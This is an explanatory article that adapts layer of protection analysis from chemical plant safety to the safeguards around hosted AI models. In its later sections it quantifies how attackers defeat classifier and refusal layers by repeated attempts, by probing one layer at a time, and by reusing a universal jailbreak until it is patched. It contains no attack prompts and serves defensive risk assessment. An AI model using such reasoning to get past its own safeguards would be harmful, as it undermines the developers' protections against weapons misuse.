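# Layer of protection analysis and the independence criterion for AI safeguards

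## How does layer of protection analysis work?

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for estimating how often a particular accident will happen despite the safeguards against it. Engineers at chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, and plants that handle flammable or toxic materials now use it routinely to decide whether they have enough protection. The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often something sets it off, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. If the result is higher than the company or its regulator will tolerate, the plant needs another safeguard or a better one.

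Much of the work is deciding which safeguards to include in the multiplication. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit a harm, and a plant may have a dozen of them for one scenario. Engineers count only those that are specific to the scenario, independent and auditable, and call each one an independent protection layer (IPL). The others may be well worth having, but engineers leave them out of the calculation. AI developers also put several safeguards between a model and the people who would misuse it, and often describe them as layers, which raises the question of whether these safeguards would meet the same criteria.

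### A gasoline tank overflows

The numbers in this example come from *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020). Chambers works for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and spent about twenty years reviewing such studies. He considers the figures representative of what companies submit, but warns that neither he nor HSE endorses them for use elsewhere.

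A ship delivers gasoline to a storage tank about 50 times a year. An automatic gauge shows the control room how full the tank is. When it is full enough, the operator has the valve closed and tells the ship to stop pumping. If nobody stops the flow in time, the tank overflows.

The analyst first has to work out what the overflow would lead to. In December 2005 a tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) put the cost at about £1 billion, with 43 minor injuries and no deaths, largely because it was early on a Sunday. Bridges and Dowell, two of the method's originators, point out that most analysts before Buncefield would have expected at worst a pool fire beside the tank.

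That mistake would have made the rest of the analysis wrong, because the tolerable frequency depends on the harm. After the explosion, industry and regulators wrote joint guidance, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). Its risk matrix treats a scenario that kills one person as broadly acceptable below 1 in 100,000 per year, and one that kills 11 to 50 people as broadly acceptable below 1 in 10 million per year. Chambers uses the stricter figure, 10⁻⁷ per year, because the explosion could reach people outside the site.

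The analyst then expresses the initiating event, which starts the scenario, as a frequency per year. Suppose someone opens the valves to the wrong tank, one that is already full. Chambers puts the chance of this error at 1 in 200 per delivery, so with 50 deliveries a year the frequency is 0.25 per year, or once every four years.

Three layers stand between the error and an overflow. A high-level alarm sounds and the control room operator responds. A second operator, out in the field, checks the level at set intervals by separate means. Finally, an automatic trip with its own level sensor shuts off the flow. Each has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when called on, and Chambers gives all three a PFD of 0.1. The core formula of LOPA is:

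mitigated frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Here that gives 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00025 overflows per year, one in 4,000 years.

An overflow leads to an explosion that harms people only if the air is calm enough for a large cloud to build up (probability 0.03, from weather records), the cloud ignites late rather than at once (0.8), and somebody is within reach (1, given the neighbours). Probabilities like these describe circumstances rather than layers, and LOPA calls them conditional modifiers. Multiplying by them reduces the frequency to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, still 60 times the target.

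The wrong tank is also only one way to start an overflow. Chambers has five:

| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Product of the PFDs | Explosions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1 × 0.137 | 0.01 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Wrong tank lined up | 0.25 | 0.001 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Free space in tank miscalculated | 0.25 | 0.001 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ship sends too much | 0.25 | 0.001 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
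| Tank valve fails open | 0.02 × 0.137 | 0.01 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All five together | | | 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ |

The factor 0.137 is the share of the year during which the tank is filling (50 fills of 24 hours each). It applies only to equipment failures, which can happen at any time, because human errors are already counted per delivery. The alarm gets no credit in the first and last rows. It takes its reading from the gauge, so it won't sound if the gauge is stuck, and under the Leadership Group's rules an alarm gets no credit if the operator would respond to it by using the valve that has failed.

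Dividing the target by the total gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ (2.19 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.00456, so the depot needs one more layer that fails no more than about once in 219 demands. An analyst who looked only at the worst row would have accepted a layer that failed once in 60 demands. Chambers wrote the paper to make this point after seeing many studies that considered only one initiating event.

### Failure probability, credit and rounding

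A layer's credit, or risk reduction factor, is 1 divided by its PFD. A layer that fails one time in ten has a credit of 10, and one that fails one time in a hundred has a credit of 100.

The PFD of a piece of equipment depends on how often the plant tests it. Suppose a trip breaks at random at a rate of λ per year and stays broken, unnoticed, until the next test. If the plant tests it every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the PFD is roughly λT/2. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 and a yearly test therefore breaks about 0.02 times a year. Testing less often raises the PFD of the same hardware.

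This also means that the core formula goes wrong when demands are frequent. Bridges and colleagues consider the same trip facing ten demands a year. The trip breaks only once in 50 years, and the next demand exposes the fault, so the correct rate is about 0.02 accidents a year, whereas the formula gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. They say that when demands on the first layer come more than twice as often as its tests, the analyst should drop the initiating frequency and start from the layer's own failure rate. All of this assumes that a layer works until it breaks, which is a reasonable assumption for a valve.

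LOPA was designed to give rough estimates. In its original form, analysts round every factor to the nearest power of ten so that they can add the exponents in their heads. For example, layers that reduce risk by factors of 10, 10 and 100 together contribute 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 powers of ten. Bridges and colleagues estimate that each input is accurate only to within a factor of ten either way, and that the result can be no more accurate than its worst input. It may well be less accurate, because the same management system covers all the equipment, so the errors probably run in the same direction. Chambers's 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ should therefore be read as "around 10⁻⁵".

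Bridges and colleagues call any calculated risk below 10⁻⁴ per year meaningless. They base this on nuclear power, where licence applications give the risk of a core meltdown as 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year. They count eight meltdowns, three of which they say never became public, in about 9,000 reactor-years. That is roughly 10⁻³ per reactor per year, a thousand times the prediction, and the five public cases alone give a similar rate. The comparison is rough, but the count would have to be very different to support 10⁻⁶.

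The target in the gasoline example is a thousand times below the level at which two of the method's inventors stop trusting the calculation. They advise distrusting the absolute number and trusting the comparison between options, which seems right for the depot. Nobody can know whether the explosion frequency is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, but in either case a reliable automatic trip will cut it by more than another ordinary alarm would.

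Bridges and colleagues are also wary of conditional modifiers. They have often seen analysts add them to "cook" a number that came out too high, and they would prefer that most people not use them. Their concern is reasonable, since in Chambers's example the weather and ignition modifiers together reduce the frequency by a factor of about 40, more than any of the three layers does. But without them, a calculation of deaths treats every overflow as an explosion, so Chambers's use of them is defensible as long as the weather data are sound.

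### Typical values

Most plants start from published tables rather than measuring every PFD themselves. The best-known table is in the method's first textbook, *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The values below are the usual starting points.

| Layer | PFD | Credit |
|---|---|---|
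| Ordinary process control system | 0.1 | 10 |
| Operator response to an alarm | 0.1 | 10 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 100 |
| Safety instrumented function, SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| Safety instrumented function, SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Safety instrumented function, SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Safety instrumented function, SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

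The process control system, the automation that runs the plant from day to day, can appear in the calculation as a layer of protection or as the cause of the problem. A manual from AIChE lists control loop failure as an initiating event with a frequency of 0.1 per year, within a range in the literature from 0.01 to 1. It also lists an error rate of about 1 in 100 for a well-trained, rested operator doing a routine task, so Chambers's 1 in 200 is a little optimistic but well inside the published range.

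The credit of 10 for an alarm is the maximum the Leadership Group allows for any alarm that runs through the ordinary control system, and for any automatic protection that does not meet IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumentation in the process industries. Analysts face a similar limit on how low a failure rate they may assume for the control system itself, and a plant cannot claim a lower rate based on a better record alone. The standard requires strict control over design and changes as well as a good record, because a minor software modification can immediately invalidate that record.

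A PFD has to cover everything that could stop the layer from working, including the actions of people around it. For relief valves, the screening PFD is 0.01, but the literature range in AIChE's corrected copy of the textbook table runs from 0.1 to 0.00001. Many relief valves also have an isolation valve next to them for maintenance, and somebody can leave it shut. Several companies shared figures on this with the committee for a later CCPS guideline. According to Bridges and colleagues, the relief valves themselves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, while the isolation valves were shut 1% to 4% of the time, despite tags certifying that they were open. The committee decided that such an arrangement should get a PFD of 0.1 until the site proves that it does better.

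A safety instrumented function is a dedicated automatic protection in which a sensor detects the danger, a logic unit processes the signal, and a valve or switch acts. Its safety integrity level (SIL) is a band of reliability, with each level ten times as demanding as the one below. The depot's gap of 0.00456 falls in SIL 2, whereas the single worst initiating event would have required only SIL 1. The installed system may be less reliable than its rating. Bridges and colleagues complain that the standards base the rating on the instruments alone and leave out mistakes such as forgetting to take the system out of bypass, which can reduce a nominal SIL 3 to SIL 1.

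### Where the method came from

Before LOPA, companies had no agreed way to decide how much protection a plant needed. Project teams argued about it, and according to CCPS, the loudest or most persistent person sometimes prevailed. A 1993 CCPS guideline outlined a way to set the reliability of automatic trips according to risk, and several companies then independently developed fuller versions. They did so partly because early standards for safety instrumentation would have required a minimum SIL for a given consequence, with little regard for other layers already in place. The companies wanted a way to show that a plant was adequately protected without meeting that minimum.

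The companies compared their experiences at a conference in Atlanta in October 1997 and agreed that a book was needed. CCPS assembled a team from firms including Dow, DuPont and Shell, and published the book in 2001. LOPA had already appeared in a draft of IEC 61511 in late 1999, and it has since become the preferred way to choose a SIL. CCPS added a guideline on enabling conditions and conditional modifiers in 2014 and another on initiating events and protection layers in 2015. In Britain, the task force set up after Buncefield recommended using LOPA to determine what overfill protection fuel depots needed.

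LOPA falls between two older kinds of study, qualitative reviews and detailed quantitative analyses. In a qualitative review such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what happens if the flow, pressure or level departs from the design. These reviews find the scenarios, and the team's judgement is enough for most of them. Fault trees and full quantitative risk analysis trace every combination of failures and take far longer. AIChE's manual suggests LOPA for perhaps 10 to 30% of scenarios and full analysis for about 1%. LOPA's originators had expected it to cover only 1 to 5%, and Bridges and colleagues complain that some clients now insist on it for every scenario.

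LOPA can simply multiply the layers' failure probabilities only because it treats the layers as independent. Bridges and colleagues say that the method does not apply when layers share parts, and that the analyst then needs a fault tree or event tree.

### The safeguards around an AI model

When an AI developer hosts a model on its own servers, every request passes through systems that the developer controls. The safeguards around such a model are together called its safeguard stack. OpenAI describes the stack for GPT-6 Astra, a model from 2026, as a combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate model, or a small probe attached to the main one, that checks prompts, responses or internal activations and can block a prompt or response. Later detection lets the company find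 abusive accounts and act against them.

Other safeguards depend on who the user is. Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted users capabilities blocked for everyone else. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not offer all of Astra's cybersecurity abilities equally to everyone. Controls can also tighten for users who raise suspicion, and OpenAI has trained the model to adjust its behaviour for those flagged as potentially high risk. A person who gets dangerous help still needs materials, skill and time, which the developer does not supply. In LOPA, the attempt at misuse is the initiating event and each of these obstacles is a candidate layer, but the analysis is complicated because a person, unlike a stuck gauge, can try again.

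Developers measure and improve their safeguards by red teaming, or authorised attempts to defeat them. The result they fear most is a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets past the safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a set of classifier systems. Against the most robust of them, nobody found a method that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method that worked on most but not all of the questions would not meet that standard, but could still do harm.

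## When does a safeguard count as an independent layer?

Analysts decide separately for each scenario whether a safeguard counts, so the same valve may count in one scenario and not in another. The European edition of IEC 61511 requires a layer to be specific, independent, dependable and auditable. A safeguard that meets only three of these four criteria gets no credit, however useful it is to the plant's operators. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) applied the criteria to studies from British fuel depots.

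### The four criteria

A layer is specific if engineers designed it to prevent or limit a particular hazardous event. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from the process safety consultancy Primatech, uses "effective" for a closely related idea, that the harm does not happen if the layer works as designed. A relief valve sized for a blocked outlet meets this criterion for that scenario, but not for a runaway reaction in the same vessel that makes gas faster than the valve can release it, even if the valve opens every time.

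*LOPA* (King, 2015), a collection of mistakes from real studies, describes a less obvious failure. One team gave the usual PFD of 0.1 to a high-temperature alarm on a fuel gas heater. The plant's alarm manual listed checks on a valve, a bypass and a flow, but no action that would stop the temperature rising. It described the consequence of ignoring the alarm as a small commercial loss, although the scenario could kill up to 16 people. The operator also had only a few minutes to respond. King thinks a PFD of 1, meaning no credit for the alarm, would be more reasonable.

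A layer is independent if it still works after the event that starts the accident and after any event that disables another credited layer. After Buncefield, according to a draft from UKOPA (2008), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, depots were to fit automatic overfill protection physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge, which makes it independent of the gauge. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at ATLAS, one of the large particle detectors at CERN, where a dedicated safety system can put the equipment into a safe state independently of the system that runs it from day to day. The gasoline depot's high-level alarm is not independent when the accident starts with a stuck gauge, because the alarm reads that gauge.

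A layer is dependable if it works as often as the analyst assumes. Its designers have to deal with both random failures, such as a worn part, and systematic ones, such as a software mistake that recurs whenever the same conditions do. Bridges and colleagues point out that a relief valve in clean gas has a very different reliability from one in acid. If a plant's records show that a valve is compromised every time technicians remove it, the plant cannot use the textbook PFD for that valve.

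Finally, someone has to be able to check the layer periodically and keep a record. An automatic trip meets this requirement if technicians can test it from the sensor through to the valve. Operators' responses to alarms often don't meet it, because most of the companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with test their instruments but have no programme for testing the people. Chambers and Pearson found the same weakness in cross-checks, where a second person confirms what the first did. Many depots claimed credit for checks that were ad hoc or otherwise fell short of the industry guidance, which calls for a formal procedure and proper records.

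### The longer list

CCPS has since proposed seven attributes. The definitions below follow Primatech's note.

| Attribute | What it requires | How a layer might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The layer works whatever the initiating event and whichever other layers have failed | The alarm reads the gauge that stuck |
| Functionality | It works in real conditions and every operating mode, and fast enough | The operator has two minutes for a ten-minute task |
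| Integrity | Its design and management can deliver the claimed PFD | Staff often leave a relief valve's isolation valve shut |
| Reliability | It works to specification for a stated period | Acid corrodes the valve between inspections |
| Auditability | Inspectors can check its design, testing and upkeep | Nobody has ever drilled the alarm response |
| Access security | Physical and administrative controls prevent accidental or unauthorised changes | Anyone on shift can bypass the trip |
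| Management of change | Someone reviews, documents and approves every modification first | A technician edits the trip's software without review |

Integrity and reliability overlap, and for a layer that sits idle until it is needed, the PFD captures most of both. The last two attributes add more, because they are meant to ensure that the layer in the plant next year is still the one the analyst assessed. King remembers a meeting where the drawing showed four tanks. The team admitted that the site had removed two of them six months earlier, then disagreed about which two were left. AI developers replace models and classifiers far more often than a depot replaces tanks, so they would have to repeat this kind of review frequently.

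### Independent of what?

Primatech's note requires a safeguard to be independent of the initiating event and its consequences, the components of every layer already credited, and the conditions that made another layer fail. In practice, people compromise this independence as much as equipment does.

If the operator who opens the valves to the wrong tank also answers the high-level alarm, the analyst gives the alarm no credit. Even if the alarm works, the operator believes the fuel is going somewhere else and may take the alarm for a fault. Assigning the alarm to another operator may not earn credit either, because Bridges and colleagues allow each work group, such as an operating shift, to appear only once in a scenario. They criticize the first LOPA textbook for not making this clear.

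That rule would change the gasoline example in the previous section. Two of the three layers that Chambers credits against the wrong-tank error depend on operators, one in the control room and one in the field. If both operators belong to the same shift, only one of them counts. If that shift also lined up the wrong tank, neither counts, and the explosion frequency for this initiating event rises from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Chambers may have had good reasons to treat the operators as independent, since one of them checks the level by separate means. But the estimate can change by a factor of 100 depending on how the work is staffed, which a diagram of the tank does not show.

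In a worse case described by Chambers and Pearson, one operator read the tank gauge and a second confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The study gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two, for a combined probability of one in a million. HSE's human factors specialists consider 0.001 very low even for one operator. According to the industry guidance, a second check may reduce the error only a little, and sometimes not at all, because people who work together at a site tend to influence each other. If the second check adds nothing, the true error probability is at least a thousand times the claimed one.

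Shared equipment is easier to find if someone traces each layer from end to end. King came across two trips that a team had credited separately against a runaway reaction. One opened the cooling water and the other opened a separate emergency supply, but both used the same temperature sensors, so King counts them as one layer. At the fuel depots, the shared part was often a valve. An alarm with its own sensor is not independent of the tank gauge's alarm if the operator responds to it by closing the valve that the gauge's alarm also relies on, because one stuck valve defeats both.

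Layers that share no instruments can still depend on the same power supply or other utility. If a power cut stops a cooling pump, an electric backup pump on the same supply does not count as an independent layer. A diesel pump might count, and so might a valve that a spring closes when the power goes out. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008), a conference paper, includes shared location as another connection between layers, since one fire can destroy two systems that are side by side.

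The same problem affects the other probabilities in the calculation. Bridges and colleagues consider a water pipe in Houston with electric heating to stop it freezing. The heating loses power once a year, and the weather is cold enough to freeze the pipe for about one week in 52, so multiplying the two gives 0.02 frozen pipes a year. But freezing weather also causes power failures. If the yearly power loss always happens in freezing weather, the pipe freezes once a year, fifty times as often.

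### Layers that are partly dependent

The simplest way to treat two dependent layers is to credit only one. Primatech's note suggests crediting either the one with the higher PFD, to be conservative, or the one that has to act first. Alternatively, an analyst can model the shared part in a fault tree and find every combination of failures that would defeat both layers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. An alarm has a PFD of 0.1 and an automatic trip has a PFD of 0.02. Both figures include failures of a valve that the alarm and the trip share, which fails once in 100 demands.

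| Treatment | Combined PFD |
|---|---|
| Multiply as if independent | 0.002 |
| Credit only the alarm | 0.1 |
| Model the valve separately | 0.011 |

In the last row, the valve fails with probability 0.01, which alone defeats both layers. If the valve works, the remaining parts of the alarm and the trip both fail with a probability of about 0.0009. Naive multiplication therefore underestimates the probability that both layers fail by a factor of five. Crediting only the alarm, which has the higher PFD and usually acts first, overestimates it by a factor of nine.

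Jin and Summers (2016), in *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, object to the all-or-nothing rule because full credit may be too optimistic and no credit is pessimistic. They combine event trees and fault trees to calculate the partial benefit, using a long-distance gas pipeline as their example. Bridges and colleagues prescribe the same methods when layers share parts.

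IEC 61511 allows two layers that share a part to count as sufficiently independent if that part is very unlikely to fail compared with everything else in them. Chambers and Pearson doubt that many sites could demonstrate this, because a site would also have to rule out systematic errors. The valve in the example above does not qualify, since it accounts for half of the trip's failures.

### The beta factor

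Two layers can also fail together without sharing any part. One technician may miscalibrate both sensors, or the same dirt may block both valves. Jin and Summers call such layers pseudo-independent. A fault tree that shows only the hardware will miss the connection, so engineers usually add a beta factor, written β. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its twin. If two similar layers each have a PFD of p, then

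probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability of a common-cause failure, and the second is the probability that both layers fail at once for separate reasons. Suppose p is 0.01 and β is 0.1. The common cause contributes 0.001 and coincidence contributes 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. Multiplying the PFDs, as LOPA does, would give 0.0001, about one-eleventh of that. Adding the second layer therefore reduces the probability of failure by a factor of about 9, rather than the 100 expected if the layers were independent. If β is only 0.02, the total is about 0.0003 and the factor is about 34.

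The formula also implies a limit on how much a second layer can add. As the components improve, coincidental failures soon become negligible, but a fixed fraction β of each component's failures still comes from the common cause, which disables both. The second layer can therefore reduce the probability of failure by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 10 when β is 0.1. Using better versions of both components does not raise this limit, but making them more different from each other can, because it can lower β.

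Engineers commonly assume a β between 1% and 10% for similar instruments, depending on how much the two differ in design, location and maintenance. The formula fits less well for quite different layers, such as an operator and a relief valve, because they don't share a single p, and β is closer to a guess. Two AI classifiers with no common parts could still be pseudo-independent if they learned from similar examples, but how often they fail together has to be measured.

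Common causes matter most when a team divides one system into two on paper. Bridges and colleagues have seen this done with a trip that has two sensors, two valves and one logic unit. Either sensor can trigger the trip, and either valve can prevent the accident. Suppose the PFDs are 0.02 for each sensor, 0.03 for each valve and 0.005 for the logic unit. A team that counts this as two separate trips gives each a PFD of 0.055 and multiplies them to get 0.003. But both paths share the logic unit, so the system's PFD can't be lower than 0.005, and the correct total is 0.0063. With a β of 0.1 for the sensors and valves, it rises to 0.011. This reduces the credit from the claimed 330 to 90 and moves the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

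### Limits on the ordinary control system

Analysts are most tempted to count the ordinary control system twice, because it runs almost everything in the plant. IEC 61511 restricts how they can count it unless the company builds it to the same standard as a safety system. When its failure is the initiating event, analysts may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. When it counts as a layer, they can give it a credit of at most 10. The textbook table reproduced in AIChE's *Examples of Active IPLs* allows this credit only if the control system is not associated with the initiating event.

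*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) explains that the limits exist to prevent unreasonable claims. One depot in the review used a fault tree to calculate that its gauge and operator together would fail about twice in 10,000 deliveries. With 192 deliveries a year, that is 0.04 failures annually, less than half the minimum. The fault tree may have been right about the parts it contained, but component data give little information about software errors, poor design or the way people use the system. Chambers and Pearson found that most studies did not adequately consider such shortcomings.

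The limit covers the whole control function, from the sensor to the valve, including the operators who take part in it. Chambers and Pearson give an example in which the sensor fails 3.5 times per million hours, the logic unit 1.5 times and the valve 5 times. Each rate is below the limit of 10 per million hours, but together they add up to 10, which only just meets it. A common mistake was to claim one of these components separately, as though the limit did not apply to the rest.

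Engineers still make the same complaint about the minimum failure rate at every LOPA meeting, according to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety engineering firm. The restriction seems justified, though, since a company can avoid it by doing the work the standard requires.

The current edition also limits how many times the control system may appear in a scenario. Kenexis gives the maximum as two, subject to further tests of independence. Bridges and colleagues count two control loops as two layers only if they have separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. The loops may share only the backplane, the part of the cabinet that the cards plug into. A spare processor that takes over when the first one fails does not meet this test, because it normally runs the same program and would repeat the same error.

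For an alarm to count as an independent layer, IEC (2003), in its guidance to the first edition of the standard, requires a documented response, enough time to carry it out and training for the operator. The alarm's sensor must not belong to the safety system, or to a control loop whose failure would require that system to act. A company that wants to claim a risk reduction of more than a factor of 10 must make the whole chain meet the standard, including the display, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses.

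### How often do analysts get it wrong?

The published reviews mostly use words like "some" and "many" to describe how often LOPA studies contain errors. UKOPA's draft reports that regulators looked at a sample of SIL assessments made after Buncefield and found fundamental errors. HSE then gave 15 LOPA studies to Chambers and colleagues, who reviewed seven in detail. Some of the studies handled dependence inconsistently, and most used some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain. The sample cannot give an error rate for the industry, because HSE's inspectors picked the studies and the reviewers knew the sites only from the documents.

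In one of the seven, the company made large errors when it estimated how often a ship would deliver more fuel than the tank could hold. It multiplied a 0.001 chance that the ship carried too much by a 0.001 chance that an independent inspector missed it and a 0.1 chance that the tank operator failed to notice, which gave one in 10 million deliveries. Chambers's later example uses one in 200 for the same event. With 25 kerosene deliveries a year, the company's initiating event frequency was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, already close to its target of 10⁻⁶ before it counted any protection layers. It then counted the operator's monitoring again as a layer.

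The same company was right to give no credit to the gauge when the gauge was the cause, and to give each alarm layer a PFD of 0.19 because either the equipment or the operator could fail. Its analysts evidently knew the independence rule and applied it to the layers, but they forgot that multiplying within the initiating event also requires independence.

The problem persisted after the industry published its rules for fuel depots in December 2009. Regulators then asked for new studies from the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind. Chambers and Pearson saw more supporting evidence in some of these studies, but dependence was again a common problem. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010), a paper by American consultants, also reports frequent confusion about the criteria over more than 15 years of work with LOPA.

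The most recent estimates come from one firm and do not quite agree. Bridges and colleagues say that analysts break the independence rule only occasionally, and rarely on purpose. Their company, Process Improvement Institute (2026), says in a poster for the same 2026 congress that most companies count the control system too many times and get a false sense of independence. Both could be true if analysts do not recognise most of the violations. These are the impressions of consultants, who probably see a disproportionate number of bad studies.

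King blames misuse of LOPA on its apparent simplicity. Teams take a number from a table, enter it in a spreadsheet and feel they have shown that the plant is safe. He particularly dislikes sheets filled in before the meeting, because the team then tends to accept the entries. Bridges and colleagues answer that the arithmetic is valid when analysts follow the rules, and that companies would follow them better if they did far fewer LOPAs and spent the time finding scenarios and maintaining the layers. They also think industry has tended to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it did not need, so they don't accept that misuse always makes a plant look safer than it is.

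The mistakes these reviews make about independence, though, are nearly all optimistic, because each extra layer makes the final number smaller. King's remedy is to have teams led by people who also know fault trees and event trees and can therefore tell when a scenario is too complicated for LOPA. That is sensible advice, but it gives up part of LOPA's appeal, which was that ordinary plant engineers could do it themselves.

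## Can the method handle a deliberate attacker?

Engineers designed LOPA for equipment that wears out and people who make honest mistakes. Someone trying to get weapons advice from an AI model wants the safeguards to fail, can try again if they hold, and can tell others about anything that works. Chemical plants now face cyberattacks too. *Rethinking Industrial Resiliency* (Daida, 2026) argues that HAZOP and LOPA no longer protect plants well enough, because both methods look for operational and mechanical failures.

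### Translating the terms

Each quantity in LOPA has a rough counterpart in misuse.

| LOPA quantity | At the fuel depot | In misuse of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Someone opens the valves to the wrong tank | Someone sets out to get help with a particular harm |
| Initiating frequency | Errors per year, from the number of deliveries | Such people per year, mostly guesswork |
| Demand | Fuel rises to the level where the trip should act | A harmful request reaches a safeguard |
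| PFD | Chance that the trip fails to stop the flow | Chance that the safeguard lets the request through |
| Conditional modifier | The air is calm | The person already has access to a laboratory |
| Mitigated frequency | Explosions per year | Harms per year in which this model helped |

The first difficulty is deciding whether to count requests or people. At the depot, one mistake with the valves makes one demand on each layer, but one person misusing a model can make hundreds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people a year seriously seek help with some attack, each sends 20 requests, and the safeguards let through one harmful request in ten. Counting requests gives 200 × 0.1 = 20 harmful answers a year. Counting people with the same PFD gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 successful person a year, which is far too low because it allows each person only one try.

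The result also covers only one developer's model. An attacker blocked by one company may switch to a competitor's model or to one with downloadable weights. Safeguards that earn a credit of 100 may therefore reduce attacks worldwide by much less than that. At the depot, by contrast, a trip that stops one tank from overflowing does not make the next tank overflow.

### What retrying does to the credit

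If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and 20 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, so about nine of the ten people in the example get what they want. The safeguards' credit falls from 10 against someone who tries once to 1.1 against someone who tries 20 times, which is almost no protection.

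| Chance of success per attempt | After 20 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

To earn a credit of 100 against 20 attempts, a safeguard would have to let through only about one harmful request in 2,000. Alternatively, the developer can reduce the number of attempts. Banning the account after three tries lowers the 0.88 to 0.27, provided the person can't open another account. A ban doesn't change p, so it would earn no credit in a test that sends single requests to the model.

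Retrying weakens a stack of layers even more if the attacker can work on them one at a time. Three independent layers that each let through one request in ten together let through one in 1,000, so an attacker who has to beat all three at once needs about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped a request, and can keep whatever got past the others, needs only about 30, because the 10 attempts for each layer add instead of multiplying.

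The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. People learn from refusals, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, but they also send slight variations of a request that was never going to work. Researchers have to measure how closely the formula fits a particular model.

### Random and systematic failures

Now suppose that one way of asking always gets past the safeguard and every other way always fails. The safeguard looks perfect until somebody finds this weakness. After that, its PFD is 1 for everyone who knows about the weakness, until the developer fixes it.

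In functional safety, the engineering of automatic protection, this is a systematic failure rather than a random one, such as a part wearing out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) quotes the definition in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, which says that only a change to the design, documentation or something similar can eliminate the cause of a systematic failure. Because software failures are systematic, Khlaaf considers techniques based on random hardware failure unsuitable for software and even less suitable for machine learning.

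A language model's failures are partly random and partly systematic. It usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request several times and then answer it. But its training determines which requests it might answer, and every user of the same version faces the same weaknesses. Frequent testing helps with a valve, which may have broken since the last test, but repeating the same test on an unchanged classifier finds nothing new.

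The difference matters even when the average failure rate is the same. If a safeguard faces 100 attempts a year and fails at random one time in ten, about ten attempts succeed every year. If instead attackers have a one in ten chance of starting each year with a method that always works, the expected number is still ten, but in most years no attempts succeed and in the occasional year all 100 do.

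The bad year will probably be worse than that, because a working method attracts more attempts. If attempts rise to 1,000 in that year, the expected number of successes is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 a year. LOPA would multiply the average number of attempts, 190, by the average PFD, 0.1, and get 19, which is too low by a factor of about five. This is the same error as with the water pipe in Houston, where the power failed in the same weather that made it necessary.

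Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, make this point about computer intrusions. Once someone discovers a hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner closes it, so the authors suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion. That resembles the advice of Bridges and colleagues for a trip that faces very frequent demands, which is to start from how often the trip breaks. For a model, the estimate would be

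successes per year = weaknesses found per year × days each stays open × serious attempts per day

Two weaknesses a year, each open for ten days and drawing five serious attempts a day, would allow 100 successful attacks a year. Fixing each within a day would reduce this to ten. Ordinary LOPA accounts for the speed of repair only through the PFD.

Engineers who cannot measure a software failure rate normally rely on the development process. Khlaaf explains that the standards call for more rigorous techniques at each higher SIL, such as formal verification and thorough testing. She doubts this would work for machine learning, because equivalent techniques were missing or unfinished when she wrote and because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A developer who wants to claim SIL 2 for a classifier therefore lacks both the failure statistics available for a valve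 and the development process used to justify a SIL for ordinary software.

### Does probability still make sense?

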